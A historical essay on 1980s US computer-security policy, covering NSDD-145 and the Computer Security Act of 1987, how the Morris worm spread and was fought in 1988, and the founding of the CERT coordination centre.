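Database companies had already heard that the Pentagon was interested in them. In May 1986, the *Washington Post* reported that defence officials wanted to limit foreign access to government and commercial technical databases (Schrage, *U.S. Seeking to Limit Access of Soviets to Computer Data*). Soviet scientists had openly said that they searched American databases through networks in Canada and Europe, which was legal. Officials were considering licences for foreign users, a "sensitive" category requiring a special password, and software to watch for searches on terms such as "phased-array radar". Latham said that if the answer was "putting a monitor on Nexis-type systems", he was for it, though he wondered how to do it without unnecessary interference.

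Nexis, a database of news articles, belonged to Mead Data Central, which also ran the legal database Lexis. Mead's general counsel told Schrage that the company would be responsive to national-security requests but knew of no official inquiries so far. Yet by Mead's account, a team from the Air Force, the CIA and the FBI did visit. The team asked for subscribers' names and asked what Mead would do if the government imposed restrictions. Either the visit came after May 1986 or the counsel had not heard about it. Mead reportedly responded to the pressure by removing unclassified technical data that the government had supplied.

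This is the best-documented case of officials approaching a company, but they had little need of NSDD-145 to do it. Their agencies had their own interest in Soviet intelligence collection and could ask questions without a new directive. Mead's customers still lost access to lawful, unclassified material, even though nobody had used a legal power. That helps explain why assurances about the limits of the directive's text did not calm people.

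The White House had not announced Poindexter's policy when Diane Fountaine, a Pentagon official who worked for Latham, spoke to a convention of the Information Industry Association in New York on 11 November 1986. She said the question was no longer whether the government would protect information but where it would apply the controls. According to the *Physics Today* article *Making waves*, this was the first public hint of the policy. Jack Simpson, Mead's president, recalled the audience asking how they could refuse customers or police their own systems.

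Pentagon officials gave different answers about its reach. Francis Sobieszczyk, who headed a scientific-information office there, said it affected only the department's own databases and communications links. AIP noted that hard-liners in the department publicly favoured restrictions on other databases they thought sensitive, and that the State and Commerce Departments weren't sure what to do about commercial ones. Latham said "sensitive" was only a label for information that needed some protection, not a new category of classification, and that lawyers had gone over it carefully.

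The government had serious reasons to act. After a run of espionage arrests in 1985, the Senate intelligence committee reported in October 1986 that spies and electronic collection had done immense damage, and that computer and telecommunications security was still fragmented. But Soviet use of a commercial database was a separate problem. It arose from what the United States published, and better passwords on federal computers would not have prevented it. Officials pursued both problems under one word, which made a plan to secure government machines look like a plan to restrict what people could read.

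Frank Carlucci, who replaced Poindexter after the Iran-contra affair, negotiated with the House committees considering the Computer Security Act and then withdrew the policy on 16 March 1987. It had lasted four and a half months. The House science committee thought its witnesses' complaints were part of the reason for the withdrawal. NSDD-145 itself remained in force. Later that year The Scientist's *Fight Looms Over Control Of U.S. Data* reported that the administration had not revised the directive, and that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment doubted whether a defence agency should control matters central to civilian interests.

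### From a training bill to a civilian alternative

The law that Carlucci was negotiating over began as a much smaller bill. Dan Glickman, a Kansas Democrat, chaired the science subcommittee that heard testimony from Neal Patrick of the 414s in 1983. Those hearings and a 1984 subcommittee report led to the bill, which Glickman introduced on 27 June 1985. It directed the Bureau of Standards to study computer security and prepare guidance, and required agencies to train their employees. The publicity around *WarGames* therefore contributed to the law that cut NSDD-145 back, but only a little, because the subcommittee had concluded by then that insiders with authorised access did more damage than hackers.

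Witnesses gave Congress plenty of evidence that civilian agencies needed help. In 1985 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies and judged every one vulnerable. Only five systems had all three kinds of safeguards (physical, technical and administrative), and only two had adequate training. A later GAO review of nine new systems at nine agencies found that none of the agencies had treated security as a design requirement.

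Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, turned Glickman's bill into a challenge to the NSA. He had written the 1965 Brooks Act, under which the Commerce Department set computer standards for the government, so NSDD-145 conflicted with his law as well as his views on secrecy. He told Glickman's subcommittee that the NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". In the autumn of 1985, his Government Operations Committee rewrote the bill to give the Bureau of Standards the authority over unclassified information that NTISSC had claimed.

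Glickman himself complained that officials could avoid the public notice and comment a rule would normally need by calling it a national security directive. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the largest civilian department, testified that he had neither seen the directive nor had any say in it. Robert Conley, who had worked on telecommunications security at the Treasury, replied that the drafters had invited all the agencies to their meetings.

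In June 1986 the science committee unanimously approved a softened version of the bill, and the NSA tried to delay it. According to the CIA memorandum *Update on Computer Security Legislation* (1986), the NSA hoped that the more sympathetic Armed Services Committee would ask to consider the bill too, and that the session would end before Congress could pass it. The White House budget office did not want the CIA to negotiate further improvements, because a better bill would be harder to oppose. The memorandum advised letting the NSA lead the opposition.

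It worked for a while. At the end of the session, House leaders brought up the bill under a shortcut that required a two-thirds majority, and it failed. But Poindexter issued his policy within weeks. When Glickman reintroduced the bill on 6 January 1987, its supporters could cite the policy's definition of "sensitive", and they had the database industry's support.

### The arguments of 1987

The GAO's position changed over this period. In June 1985 it had called NSDD-145 a positive step. Its main criticism, in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), was that the directive left out sensitive information unrelated to national security. It also expected confusion over which agency was responsible for what. In October, *Computer Security Research and Training Act of 1985, H.R. 2889* (1985) repeated the criticism about the omitted information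 and also criticized the directive for not dividing responsibilities between the Defense Department and civilian agencies.

By February 1987 the Steering Group had supplied the missing definition. Socolar (1987), in *The Computer Security Act of 1987*, testified for the GAO that the directive and Poindexter's policy gave the military a "worrisome" degree of control over information in the civilian domain. He reminded the committee that the GAO had called the directive's scope too open-ended at a hearing on 18 September 1985. Latham had answered that it was aimed solely at information affecting national security, but the definition the Steering Group adopted thirteen months later plainly went further.

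This seems to me the most damaging fact in the dispute, though "broken promise" may be unfair to Latham, who chaired the committee below the Steering Group and did not sign the policy.

 

Civil-liberties and industry witnesses objected to the policy for several reasons. Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that existing statutes already protected classified information and trade secrets. He added that citizens would have no way to overturn the NSA's decisions about what was sensitive, because the agency had no public charter. John Richardson, for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, feared that researchers would lose access to each other's unclassified work. He supported the bill but thought its definition of "sensitive" was also too broad. Simpson of Mead said that no "magical transformation" occurred when somebody typed an unclassified document into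 a computer.

Bankers objected for a more practical reason. They protected electronic transfers with the Bureau's public Data Encryption Standard, which the NSA now said it would not recertify after 1988. A BankAmerica manager testified that the decision was slowing work on securing transfers.

Latham and William Odom, the army general who directed the NSA, defended the directive on 26 February 1987. Latham pointed out that cabinet-level civilians headed the structure. Odom had written to the science committee a year earlier that each agency would decide for itself what was sensitive. Both men praised the Bureau of Standards but said the bill would have it repeat work the NSA was already doing well. Odom expected the government to end up with two programmes for building secure computers, one for civilian agencies and one for the military.

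Latham was right about the cabinet members, but they were unlikely to supervise technical standards closely, and NSA staff served every layer beneath them. Odom's point about duplication was better, since Kammer conceded that the NSA had skills the Bureau lacked and would probably never acquire. Kammer also said the two agencies had worked together satisfactorily and no conflict had yet arisen. Apart from the pressure on database companies, Congress was acting mostly on concerns about what the NSA might do with its position, and on doubts about whether officials would keep to the limits they described.

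The administration settled on 12 May, when James Miller, the budget director, wrote that it would support a bill under which the Bureau would treat the NSA's technical guidelines as advice. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology approved the bill eight days later by a unanimous voice vote. The House passed it on 22 June and the Senate on 21 December, and Reagan signed it on 8 January 1988.

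### What the Computer Security Act changed

The *Computer Security Act of 1987* (U.S. Congress, 1988) made the Bureau of Standards responsible for security standards and guidelines for sensitive, unclassified information in federal computer systems. The Bureau had to draw on the NSA's guidelines, but only where it found them consistent with what civilian systems needed. The Secretary of Commerce would issue the standards and could make them compulsory. The president could overrule the Secretary, but had to do so personally and notify Congress.

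The NSA kept its authority over classified systems. The act also exempted systems used for intelligence, codes, military command and weapons, even if their contents were unclassified. For all other systems, the NSA became an adviser. It received copies of agencies' security plans for comment, and at least one of its employees would sit on a new advisory board. The board would have a chairman and twelve members, most of them from outside the government.

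Each agency had six months to identify its systems with sensitive information and a year to write a security plan for each. It also had to give regular training to everyone who managed, used or operated its computers, which had been Glickman's original goal.

The act's definition of "sensitive" is nearly as wide as Poindexter's. It covers information whose loss or misuse could harm the national interest, the conduct of federal programmes or personal privacy. Congress made the definition safer by limiting what officials could do with it. The label determined which kinds of information the Bureau wrote standards for, and section 8 barred agencies from using the act to withhold records from the public or control privately owned information. The House science committee said it had databases such as Lexis and Nexis in mind.

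The act gave the Bureau this work but no money to do it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Bureau would need another $4 million to $5 million a year, and that planning and training would cost other agencies $20 million to $25 million in 1988 and slightly less in later years. The Bureau had to seek its funding through annual appropriations or charge other agencies for its services, as Kammer had suggested. Socolar had warned that its capability would have to grow significantly. The act thus settled the Bureau's authority much more firmly than its capacity, and the NSA still had most of the experts.

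The act also made no provision for emergencies. The GAO had noted in June 1985 that NSDD-145 fell short of what Glickman's subcommittee wanted on reporting computer abuse, and the act did not create a reporting system either. It gave the Bureau new duties in standards, guidance, research and advice, but nobody had to take reports during an attack or coordinate a repair across agencies. The Morris worm appeared ten months after Reagan signed the act.

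### What NSD-42 kept

The NSA soon regained some influence over civilian standards. In 1989 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Bureau, which Congress had renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). EPIC describes the memorandum as an attempt to transfer NIST's authority back to the NSA. The memorandum could not repeal the statute, but it did create a joint technical working group. EPIC blames that group for the Clipper chip, an encryption device designed so that the government could recover its keys.

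President George H. W. Bush replaced NSDD-145 on 5 July 1990 with National Security Directive 42 (NSD-42), *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (National Security Council, 1990). The main change, reflected in the title, is that the directive covers only national security systems, meaning those that hold classified information or serve the intelligence and military purposes that Congress had exempted. It expressly gives no authority over other systems, and it drops the old provisions on encouraging private companies to protect their own information.

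Bush kept most of the structure within that narrower field. The Secretary of Defense remained Executive Agent, and the NSA's director remained National Manager, with a technical centre and the power to approve standards. NTISSC became the National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee, but the same Pentagon official chaired it and the NSA still supplied its secretariat. A policy committee under the Defense Department replaced the cabinet-level Steering Group, so the civilian supervision that Latham had stressed in 1987 became weaker once the structure no longer covered civilian systems.

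Marc Rotenberg, then at Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and later EPIC's director, requested the text in September 1990. The National Security Council did not send it to him until April 1992, and then only with passages removed.

The committee became the Committee on National Security Systems in 2001. Congress replaced much of the Computer Security Act with a new information-security law in 2002, but NIST kept the job of writing standards for civilian agencies. In January 2022 President Joe Biden reaffirmed the NSA director's role as National Manager under NSD-42. He also required agencies to report suspected break-ins on national security systems to the director, and let the director order emergency measures to protect those systems.

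## How did the Morris worm spread, and what did the response to it lack?

On the evening of 2 November 1988, ten months after Reagan signed the Computer Security Act, computers across the United States began to slow down, and some stopped. Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, had written the worm that caused this. Within about two days, a loose group of programmers, most of them at universities, had analyzed the worm and published fixes, but many people who needed the fixes did not get them in time.

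Most of the detail about the Morris worm comes from people who fought it. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, gave an hour-by-hour chronology from Purdue University, and Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, described the events from MIT. Spafford called the program a worm and Eichin and Rochlis called it a virus, as did most newspapers, but they largely agreed on how it worked.

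### Four ways in

The worm could run only on Sun-3 workstations and VAX minicomputers that used a version of the Unix operating system based on the University of California, Berkeley's. These were the most popular machines on the Internet, but most computers on it were never in danger.

One way the worm got in was through sendmail, the program that delivered email on most of these machines. Sendmail had a debugging mode for testers that let a sender put commands in place of the recipient's address, and the receiving machine would run them. Manufacturers and administrators often left this mode on because sendmail was hard to configure. Several people had told Berkeley about the problem, but its next release still had the mode on by default.

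The worm also attacked finger, a service that gives out information about a computer's users, such as their full names and telephone numbers. The finger program copied each incoming request into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit. The worm sent a request that was slightly too long, and the excess overwrote neighbouring memory that controlled what the machine would do next. The machine then followed the worm's instructions. This worked only on VAXes, while on Suns the finger program just crashed.

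The worm also spread by exploiting trust between computers. To save typing, users and administrators could list other computers whose users could log in without a password. The worm read these lists to find likely targets. Trust was often mutual, so a listed computer would probably accept logins without a password from the computer that held the list.

Finally, the worm guessed passwords. Each computer kept its users' passwords in scrambled form in a file that anyone could read. Nobody could easily unscramble them, but a program could scramble a guess and check whether the result matched. These attempts left no trace in the security logs. The worm tried the account name, the user's own names and some simple variations, then 432 words it carried, then the computer's spelling dictionary of about 24,000 words. Some sites told Spafford that it had quickly broken more than half of their passwords.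 Many people used the same password everywhere, so one correct guess could open their accounts on other machines.

Once inside a computer, the worm hid by deleting its files from the disk, taking the name of an ordinary Unix program, and replacing itself with a fresh copy every few minutes so that no copy seemed to run for long. It almost never gained administrator privileges, and it didn't try to destroy anything or leave behind code that would activate later.

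### Why a program that destroyed nothing stopped machines

Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention, according to the Second Circuit's judgment on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991). To limit it to one copy per machine, he had each new copy check whether another was already running. If so, one of the two, chosen at random, would quit. Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by making their computers falsely report an existing copy, so in one case in seven he had the new copy keep running regardless.

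The sources describe this exception differently. According to the judges, the worm duplicated itself every seventh time a computer responded that it already had a copy. Eichin and Rochlis found that each new copy had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check altogether. Spafford, who had studied two independent reconstructions of the code for an earlier report, *The Internet Worm Program*, agreed and called the copies that skipped it "immortal". The second account is more reliable on this point because it comes from people who read the code.

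The two versions leave nearly the same number of copies running. Suppose that 70 copies reach one machine. On average, one in seven skips the check, so 10 stay permanently. If the check works perfectly for the other 60, they eliminate one another until one is left, which makes 11. In the judges' version, the first copy finds no other copy and stays. Each of the next 69 finds one already there, and every seventh of these stays, which adds nine and makes 10.

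Seventy was a plausible number. One physics computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts through the finger service between midnight and 7:30 a.m., all from machines at Cornell. If every attempt had succeeded, about 32 copies of the worm would have remained. Morris had expected far fewer repeat visits. He had also counted on administrators shutting down their machines every week or two, which would have cleared out the accumulated copies.

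The one-in-seven rule accounts for only part of the problem, because the check for other copies also worked badly in the remaining six cases out of seven. A copy selected at random to quit first gathered the names of machines and users, tried the obvious passwords on every account, and then tried ten words from its own list. Copies that arrived within a few seconds of each other could all fail to detect one another, after which all but one became immune to later checks. On a busy machine, the exchange between two copies could time out, and both would keep running. Extra copies slowed the machine further, making it less able to remove them. A machine with many copies also attacked neighbouring machines more often.

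Administrators measured the strain by the number of programs waiting for a turn on the processor. A gateway (a machine that passes traffic between networks) usually had fewer than ten waiting at night. At the University of Utah, the number reached 100 within about an hour of infection. Princeton's main computer crashed with 68 programs waiting.

Morris's mistake also exposed the worm. As Eichin and Rochlis point out, people noticed it because reinfection overloaded their machines. A version that ran only one copy per machine might have stayed hidden for much longer.

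### Wednesday night

Accounts of when the worm was released differ by three and a half hours. The earliest time comes from Cornell's mail logs, which show the worm running at 5:02 p.m. Eastern and reaching a second Cornell machine two minutes later. The logs also record tests of the sendmail attack from as early as 19 October. Spafford left open whether the 5:02 run was a final test or the release.

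The five o'clock run was probably a test. The Wall Street Journal's *Spreading a Virus* (1988) puts the start of the attack between nine and ten, and once it began, it crossed the country in about an hour. A program that spread that fast would probably have been noticed if it had been loose since five. Spafford's chronology seems to contradict this, listing infections at MIT at about six and at the RAND Corporation at 6:30. But RAND is in California, and Mike Muuss, an Army researcher, later reported that the worm arrived there at nine Eastern time or soon after. Since 6:30 in California is 9:30 in the East, Spafford probably recorded a Pacific time without converting it. The MIT entry, which he gives only roughly and partly from somebody else's chronology, may have the same error.

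*The Morris Worm*, an unsigned account for the thirtieth anniversary, says the worm was released from a computer at MIT at around 8:30 p.m. Eastern on 2 November. No other source gives that hour, but it is the best available estimate because it fits the reported infections better than any other hour. The judges also found that Morris had started the worm at MIT, to disguise its origin.

Stanford found the worm at 9 p.m. At MIT's Media Lab, Pascal Chesnais saw strange processes after 10 p.m. and took them for a runaway local program. He and some colleagues killed the processes and went out for dinner, and only afterwards worked out that the worm was coming in by mail. Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley at Berkeley noticed an unusual load on a gateway shortly after 10:04 p.m. By 11:40 p.m. the Berkeley group knew that the worm was using sendmail and the trust between machines to spread.

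Russell Brand of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California was at home editing a paper on computer security when the load on his machine suddenly rose a thousandfold. The laboratory gives the time as about 10 p.m., presumably Pacific time, which would be 1 a.m. Eastern. He contacted fellow students at Berkeley, who confirmed the attack. One of them, Peter Yee, wrote "We are under attack" to a mailing list for network specialists at about 2:30 a.m. Eastern.

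### Repairs and analysis, Thursday to Saturday

Just before six on Thursday morning, Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out the first repair, which turned off sendmail's debugging mode. He also suggested renaming the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, because the worm had to use it on each new machine. Renaming it would also block routes that nobody had yet discovered.

That afternoon, staff at Purdue found that the worm was getting back into machines whose mail program they had already repaired. Spafford sent out a warning that the repair was not enough. According to him, people at Berkeley and MIT had known this for more than twelve hours and had not publicised it.

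Responders still needed to understand how the worm used the finger program to break into computers. Edward Wang at Berkeley worked this out at about eight on Thursday morning and mailed his explanation to a colleague, who didn't read it. Programmers at Purdue, MIT and the University of Rochester worked it out again that evening. Bostic posted repairs for finger and sendmail at 7:19 p.m. Two hours later Purdue confirmed a simpler defence that needed no change to any program. An administrator could stop the worm from installing itself by creating a directory with a name that the worm needed for one of its files.

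The repairs kept the worm out, but many people feared that it had already quietly altered files. Two students at MIT, Stan Zanarotti and Ted Ts'o, had captured a copy and decoded most of its text by nine that evening. After watching the story on the eleven o'clock news, the MIT group decided to reconstruct the whole program. They divided up its routines and translated them by hand from processor instructions into code a programmer could read. By 3:40 a.m. on Friday they also had the worm running on a small test network, where they could watch what it attacked.

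MIT finished reconstructing the worm's code at about five in the morning and Berkeley at about nine. At noon the MIT group could tell about ten camera crews that the worm had not destroyed any data. Bostic sent out his final fixes soon after five that afternoon. A few copies of the worm survived on the network until early December.

William Scherlis of DARPA recalled that different groups had different fragments of the answer. He and his colleague Stephen Squires helped them check their fixes and spread them across the network, he said, and answered questions from people who were affected. Gary Anthes, writing in Communications of the ACM, credits the two with leading the response over 72 chaotic hours. "Leading" looks too strong, because Scherlis's own account is more modest, neither man appears in Spafford's chronology, and participants at a meeting on 8 November concluded that university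 experts had done most of the work and government staff rather little. But Scherlis and Squires saw the whole confused response from its center, and six days after the attack they sent DARPA's director a memo proposing a permanent response team.

A friend of Morris's telephoned the *New York Times* anonymously to say that the worm was a harmless experiment gone wrong, and in a later call accidentally revealed Morris's initials, RTM. The paper then named Morris on Saturday 5 November. His father, also Robert Morris, was chief scientist of the NSA's National Computer Security Center.

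### Fixes that did not arrive

The people fighting the worm communicated mostly through the network it was clogging. Spafford's chronology and Eichin and Rochlis's account describe what happened to some of the most useful messages.

| Message | Sent (Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous warning from Harvard, with three steps to stop the worm | Thursday, 3:34 a.m. | Reached MIT on Saturday at 5:59 a.m. |
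| Wang's explanation of the finger attack, within Berkeley | Thursday, about 8 a.m. | Lay unread for more than 12 hours |
| Spafford's first warning, from Purdue | Thursday, 8:18 a.m. | Reached the University of Maryland at 9 p.m. |
| Purdue's explanation of the finger attack | Thursday, about 6 p.m. | Never left Purdue, because of a mail error |
| Bostic's repairs for both programs | Thursday, 7:19 p.m. | Arrived corrupted; many sites had no good copy until Friday |

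The Harvard warning came from Andy Sudduth, a friend whom Morris had telephoned when he realised what was happening. Its first instruction was to turn off or repair the finger program, several hours before anybody fighting the worm had worked out that it spread that way. Eichin and Rochlis wrote that the message took 20 hours to get past one mail relay and another six to reach MIT. Later accounts, including one in Communications of the ACM, also give the total as 26 hours. But the message's routing record, which Eichin and Rochlis printed, shows just over 50 hours. They apparently subtracted the clock times and missed a day.

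Prompt delivery might not have helped much. The message was anonymous, and its author hoped that it was "a hoax". An administrator who read it at four in the morning could not have told whether the advice was a cure or a second attack. People fighting the worm also had difficulty trusting each other. When MIT telephoned Berkeley at 5:45 on Friday morning to exchange code, the callers had trouble convincing the person who answered that they weren't the culprit.

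Much of the delay arose because many sites shut down their mail as soon as they heard that the worm was using it. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake, because it blocked warnings while the worm could still get in by other routes. Some of these sites also relayed mail for others, so their neighbours lost the warnings too. The relay that held up Sudduth's message was down for most of the crisis. At 11:30 on Thursday morning the Defense Communications Agency closed the mail links between the ARPANET and MILNET, its military counterpart, and kept them closed for almost a day.

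Disconnecting completely did stop the worm. Early on Thursday, Livermore cut the links among its 825 unclassified computers and between them and the Internet. Only six became infected and none crashed. Livermore could manage without the network because its staff had learned of the attack early and were already working with Berkeley. Five other national laboratories, the National Science Foundation's supercomputer centres and the NSA called Livermore for help. A site without contacts could protect its machines by disconnecting them, but then had to wait for someone to phone with the fix.

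### Whom do you call?

Nobody kept a list of whom to call in an emergency. Eichin and Rochlis gave the example of needing to reach the manager of Ohio State University's network at three in the morning. Two graduate students at MIT rang Peter Yee several times on Thursday morning before they got through to Phil Lapsley. The only reliable way to get a message onto the main technical mailing list quickly was to ring Mark Lottor at SRI, the research institute that handled the mailing list, and ask him to push the queue through by hand.

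The response worked when people called others they knew. Spafford forwarded the first repair to more than 30 administrators, most of whom had not yet heard of the worm. His list eventually grew to over 300 people, but someone who knew nobody on it might first hear about the worm from television. Researchers at the Los Alamos laboratory received conflicting advice about repairs and had no Unix expert on site to say which to trust.

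GAO's *Computer Security*, a June 1989 report to Congress, traced much of this to how the Internet was organised. The Internet consisted of more than 500 networks, each with its own sponsor, and no organisation managed the whole. The owners of each computer were responsible for its security. According to a Defense Communications Agency account that GAO drew on, users who found the worm did not know whom to tell, nobody had a plan for such an emergency, and users, network operators and manufacturers were unsure who was supposed to protect what.

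Some manufacturers were also slow to supply fixes. Sites with the source code, the human-readable version of a program, could make Bostic's repairs themselves, but most customers had to wait for the manufacturer. Sun reportedly published a fix within five days, but more than a month after the attack several other companies had still not supplied one. Officials at one large manufacturer told the GAO that a single flaw could mean preparing about a dozen different patches, testing each one, and distributing them to customers the company could not always identify.

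The National Computer Security Center met in Baltimore on 8 November to discuss the worm. Eichin and Rochlis, who brought a rough draft of their paper, remarked that no manufacturer took part. Participants called for a centre that could take reports of problems and send out solutions. *Post Mortem of 3 November Attack*, the record of the meeting, adds the caveat that the Computer Security Act had divided responsibility between NIST and the NSA, and that the recommendations "clearly fall into both areas". The division was awkward because, as the worm had just shown, the same flaw could be present in a university's machines and a military laboratory's.

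Official standing did not guarantee good coordination. The university teams had agreed to explain how the worm worked but to keep their reconstructed code private, because anyone could have added a destructive line and released it again. On 9 November a Purdue programmer offered colleagues a much cruder listing of the worm. The National Computer Security Center rang several people at the university to get it removed, the matter reached Purdue's president, and somebody deleted the file. Eichin and Rochlis thought the centre had worried about the wrong thing, since any infected site could produce such a listing. The centre's manner also annoyed people whose help it would need in later incidents.

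The GAO supported the response teams that agencies had begun to plan, but did not think they were enough, because someone still had to coordinate them and decide how manufacturers and users should handle repairs. It recommended that the president's science adviser set up a group of the agencies that funded the research networks, to act as a "security focal point" for the whole Internet.

### Where "6,000 machines" came from

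According to nearly every account, the worm infected about 6,000 of the Internet's 60,000 computers. The 60,000 is a reasonable estimate that Lottor had presented to network engineers in October 1988. The 6,000 comes from an interview that a Boston television crew held on Thursday evening with James Bruce and Jeff Schiller, who ran computing and networks at MIT. They said that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 per cent of MIT's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis admitted that the 10 per cent was "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole Internet and got 6,000. Some explained the calculation, while others just wrote "at least 6,000".

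The share of machines infected varied widely between sites, so MIT's figure could not have represented them all even if it had been a proper count. The worm infected between a third and a half of the more than 120 machines at one SRI centre, but only six of 825 at Livermore. At the University of Pennsylvania, it made 210 attempts in twelve hours without infecting any machine.

A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the Internet told the GAO that 1,000 to 3,000 infected machines was a more accurate estimate. Spafford estimated that the worm infected less than 5 per cent of machines, which would be under 3,000. But a Stanford administrator wrote on the Friday that it had reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines on his campus. If he was right, Stanford alone had more infected machines than the Harvard researcher's minimum, but he was writing to a mailing list in the middle of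 the crisis and may not have counted. The low thousands seem the best estimate, partly because the Harvard researcher asked people at different sites, although those who answered were hardly a random sample.

The GAO wrote in its main summary that the worm had "reportedly" infected up to 6,000 computers. It explained where that figure came from and noted that nobody had made an official estimate, but the short abstract on its website gives the figure without "reportedly".

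The cost is even less certain. The Harvard researcher estimated it at between $100,000 and $10 million. The low end must be too low if the GAO's other figures are right, since NASA's Ames Research Center estimated its losses at $72,500 and Livermore at $100,000. Livermore's figure works out at nearly $17,000 for each of its six infected machines. Most of the money went on staff time, and staff had to check hundreds of machines that turned out to be clean, so the number of infected computers is a poor guide to the disruption. The appeal judges gave a range of $200 to more than $53,000 per site, so they were evidently using different sites or counting different costs.

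All these figures are for a program that did no deliberate damage. Computer experts told the GAO that a slightly altered version could have erased files, or changed them without anyone noticing for weeks.

### The conviction

A federal jury in Syracuse convicted Morris in early 1990, making him the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Prosecutors sought at least some time in jail, according to the Roanoke Times (1990), and the maximum was five years and a $250,000 fine. In May, Judge Howard Munson sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, which Spafford (1994) notes was outside the federal guidelines. Morris appealed on the ground that he had not meant to stop anyone from using their computers. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction in 1991. The judges held that the government had to prove he intended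 to enter the machines without authorisation, but not that he intended the harm that followed. They also rejected his argument that, as a legitimate user of several computers on the network, he had at most exceeded his authorised access, because he had used sendmail and finger to get into computers where he had no account, rather than to send mail or look up users.

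## How was the first emergency response team set up, and how well did it work?

On 14 November 1988, twelve days after Robert Morris released his worm, DARPA agreed to pay for a permanent response team. It announced the team on 6 December, and the first call came that night. DARPA meant the team's coordinating office, CERT/CC, to be a prototype. Other officials were planning a larger national centre under the NSA and NIST, but they were still writing letters about it after CERT/CC had started taking calls.

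### A memo and a handshake

More than 75 people from government, universities and industry attended the National Computer Security Center's meeting on 8 November. They unanimously backed eleven recommendations, which appear in the Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988). The first was for a coordination centre that NIST and the NSA would support together. It would offer help at any hour, but at night somebody could answer by pager instead of staying in the building.

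Most of the other recommendations came from the previous week's problems. The participants wanted a bank of telephone lines that would play recorded news and transmit patches, and a standard way to check who had sent a fix. They also wanted legal protection for anyone who, in good faith, sent out a fix that caused damage. And they advised the government to stay on good terms with the "old boy network" of computer scientists that had stopped the worm, because the government would need their trust next time.

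On the same day, Scherlis and Squires recommended a National Computer Infection Action Team to the director of DARPA (*Account of the 2 November 1988 internet virus*, 1988). According to Claims Journal (2015), the two men had agreed that they never wanted to do anything like that again, but they expected more attacks as the Internet grew. Their team would coordinate the response to emergencies, look into rumours of attacks and encourage prevention. Rumours were worth investigating because a false report of a coming virus in May 1988 had set off a great deal of defensive work. In November, DARPA reused many of its procedures from that hoax.

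Scherlis and Squires wanted senior military officers to head the team, to give it authority, with a working group of officials below them. Its core members would be the "Associates", elite programmers from industry, government and universities who would serve for limited terms and treat their selection as an honour. A small permanent staff would keep a list of experts, a free telephone number and two computers, one of them off the Internet so that people could dial into it if the network went down.

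DARPA settled on a much simpler arrangement. On 14 November Craig Fields, its deputy director for research, ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and they agreed that the SEI would start the team. Richard Pethia, the SEI manager who was chosen to run it, later called this "a handshake agreement". The quotation comes from *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of incident response that draws on interviews with seventeen of the field's early leaders.

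A Pentagon committee met the same day to discuss the worm. Its members thought the department had escaped a major catastrophe partly because of an extraordinary effort by a few talented people and partly because of the kind of program the worm was. They wanted a national centre staffed at all hours. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) named the SEI's prototype as the model for this centre, although the prototype had barely started. Fields, one of the officials who cleared the report by telephone four days later, may have asked for the mention.

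The national centre depended on several departments, because the committee wanted NIST and the NSA to design it together. The committee's report reached the Secretary of Defense's office on 5 December, the day before DARPA's announcement. On 20 December the Department of Defense (1988) sent the findings to the Secretary of Commerce in a letter from Frank Carlucci, by then Secretary of Defense. Six months later, GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) did not include the national centre in its list of what agencies had done about the worm.

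The SEI could start sooner because it already had funding, offices, programmers, and contacts in both the armed forces and the universities. It was a federally funded research and development center, a type of institute that the government supports long term to do work it can't easily get from its own staff or ordinary contractors. The Defense Department had set it up in 1984, and Carnegie Mellon University had won a five-year, $100 million contract to run it. DARPA sponsored the institute, and the Air Force handled the contract. Fields could therefore give it a new task without creating an organisation or waiting for Congress to pass a law.

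### What DARPA promised

A surviving copy of the announcement is dated 13 December. Slayton and Clarke date the press release a week earlier, so the later date is probably when it was reposted.

DARPA (1988) argued that there were too many kinds of computer and network for any one organisation to keep all the necessary experts on its staff, so an organised community would have to find the solutions, much as with biological viruses. The "team" in the name was this community. CERT/CC was the small office in Pittsburgh that would put its members in touch with one another, with the affected sites and, where appropriate, with the government. The office would also collect reports of vulnerabilities and encourage people to get the flaws fixed before anyone attacked. Pethia described its first duty as being "a reliable, trusted, 24 hour, single point of contact for computer emergencies".

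CERT/CC could recommend that a site install a repair or that a manufacturer write one, but it could not compel either to do so. Its staff told the GAO that they would have to earn credibility before people acted on their advice.

DARPA also limited CERT/CC to serving researchers on the Internet. Other networks would create their own teams, and NIST and the National Computer Security Center would coordinate the effort. This limit made the job small enough to start at once, but also meant that CERT/CC needed other teams from the beginning.

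### The people who answered the phone

By the end of the first week, Pethia had found four people at the SEI to work on the project part-time. By mid-1989 the coordination centre had a staff of five, and more than 100 outside specialists had agreed to take calls about problems in their fields. DARPA funded the centre, and CERT officials expected to rely on that money for three to five years, until Internet users saw the team's value and found another way to fund it.

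The team's early members were not the elite programmers Scherlis and Squires had pictured. Most had not been in the group that fought the worm, and some had never worked on computer security. Mark Zajicek, an electrical engineer, joined because he happened to be working for Pethia. Georgia Killcrece, Pethia's administrative assistant, saw what the others were doing, decided she could do it too, and later became a leader in helping new teams get started. Kenneth van Wyk, who had more experience and ran a mailing list about computer viruses, joined in June 1989 after Spafford helped recruit him.

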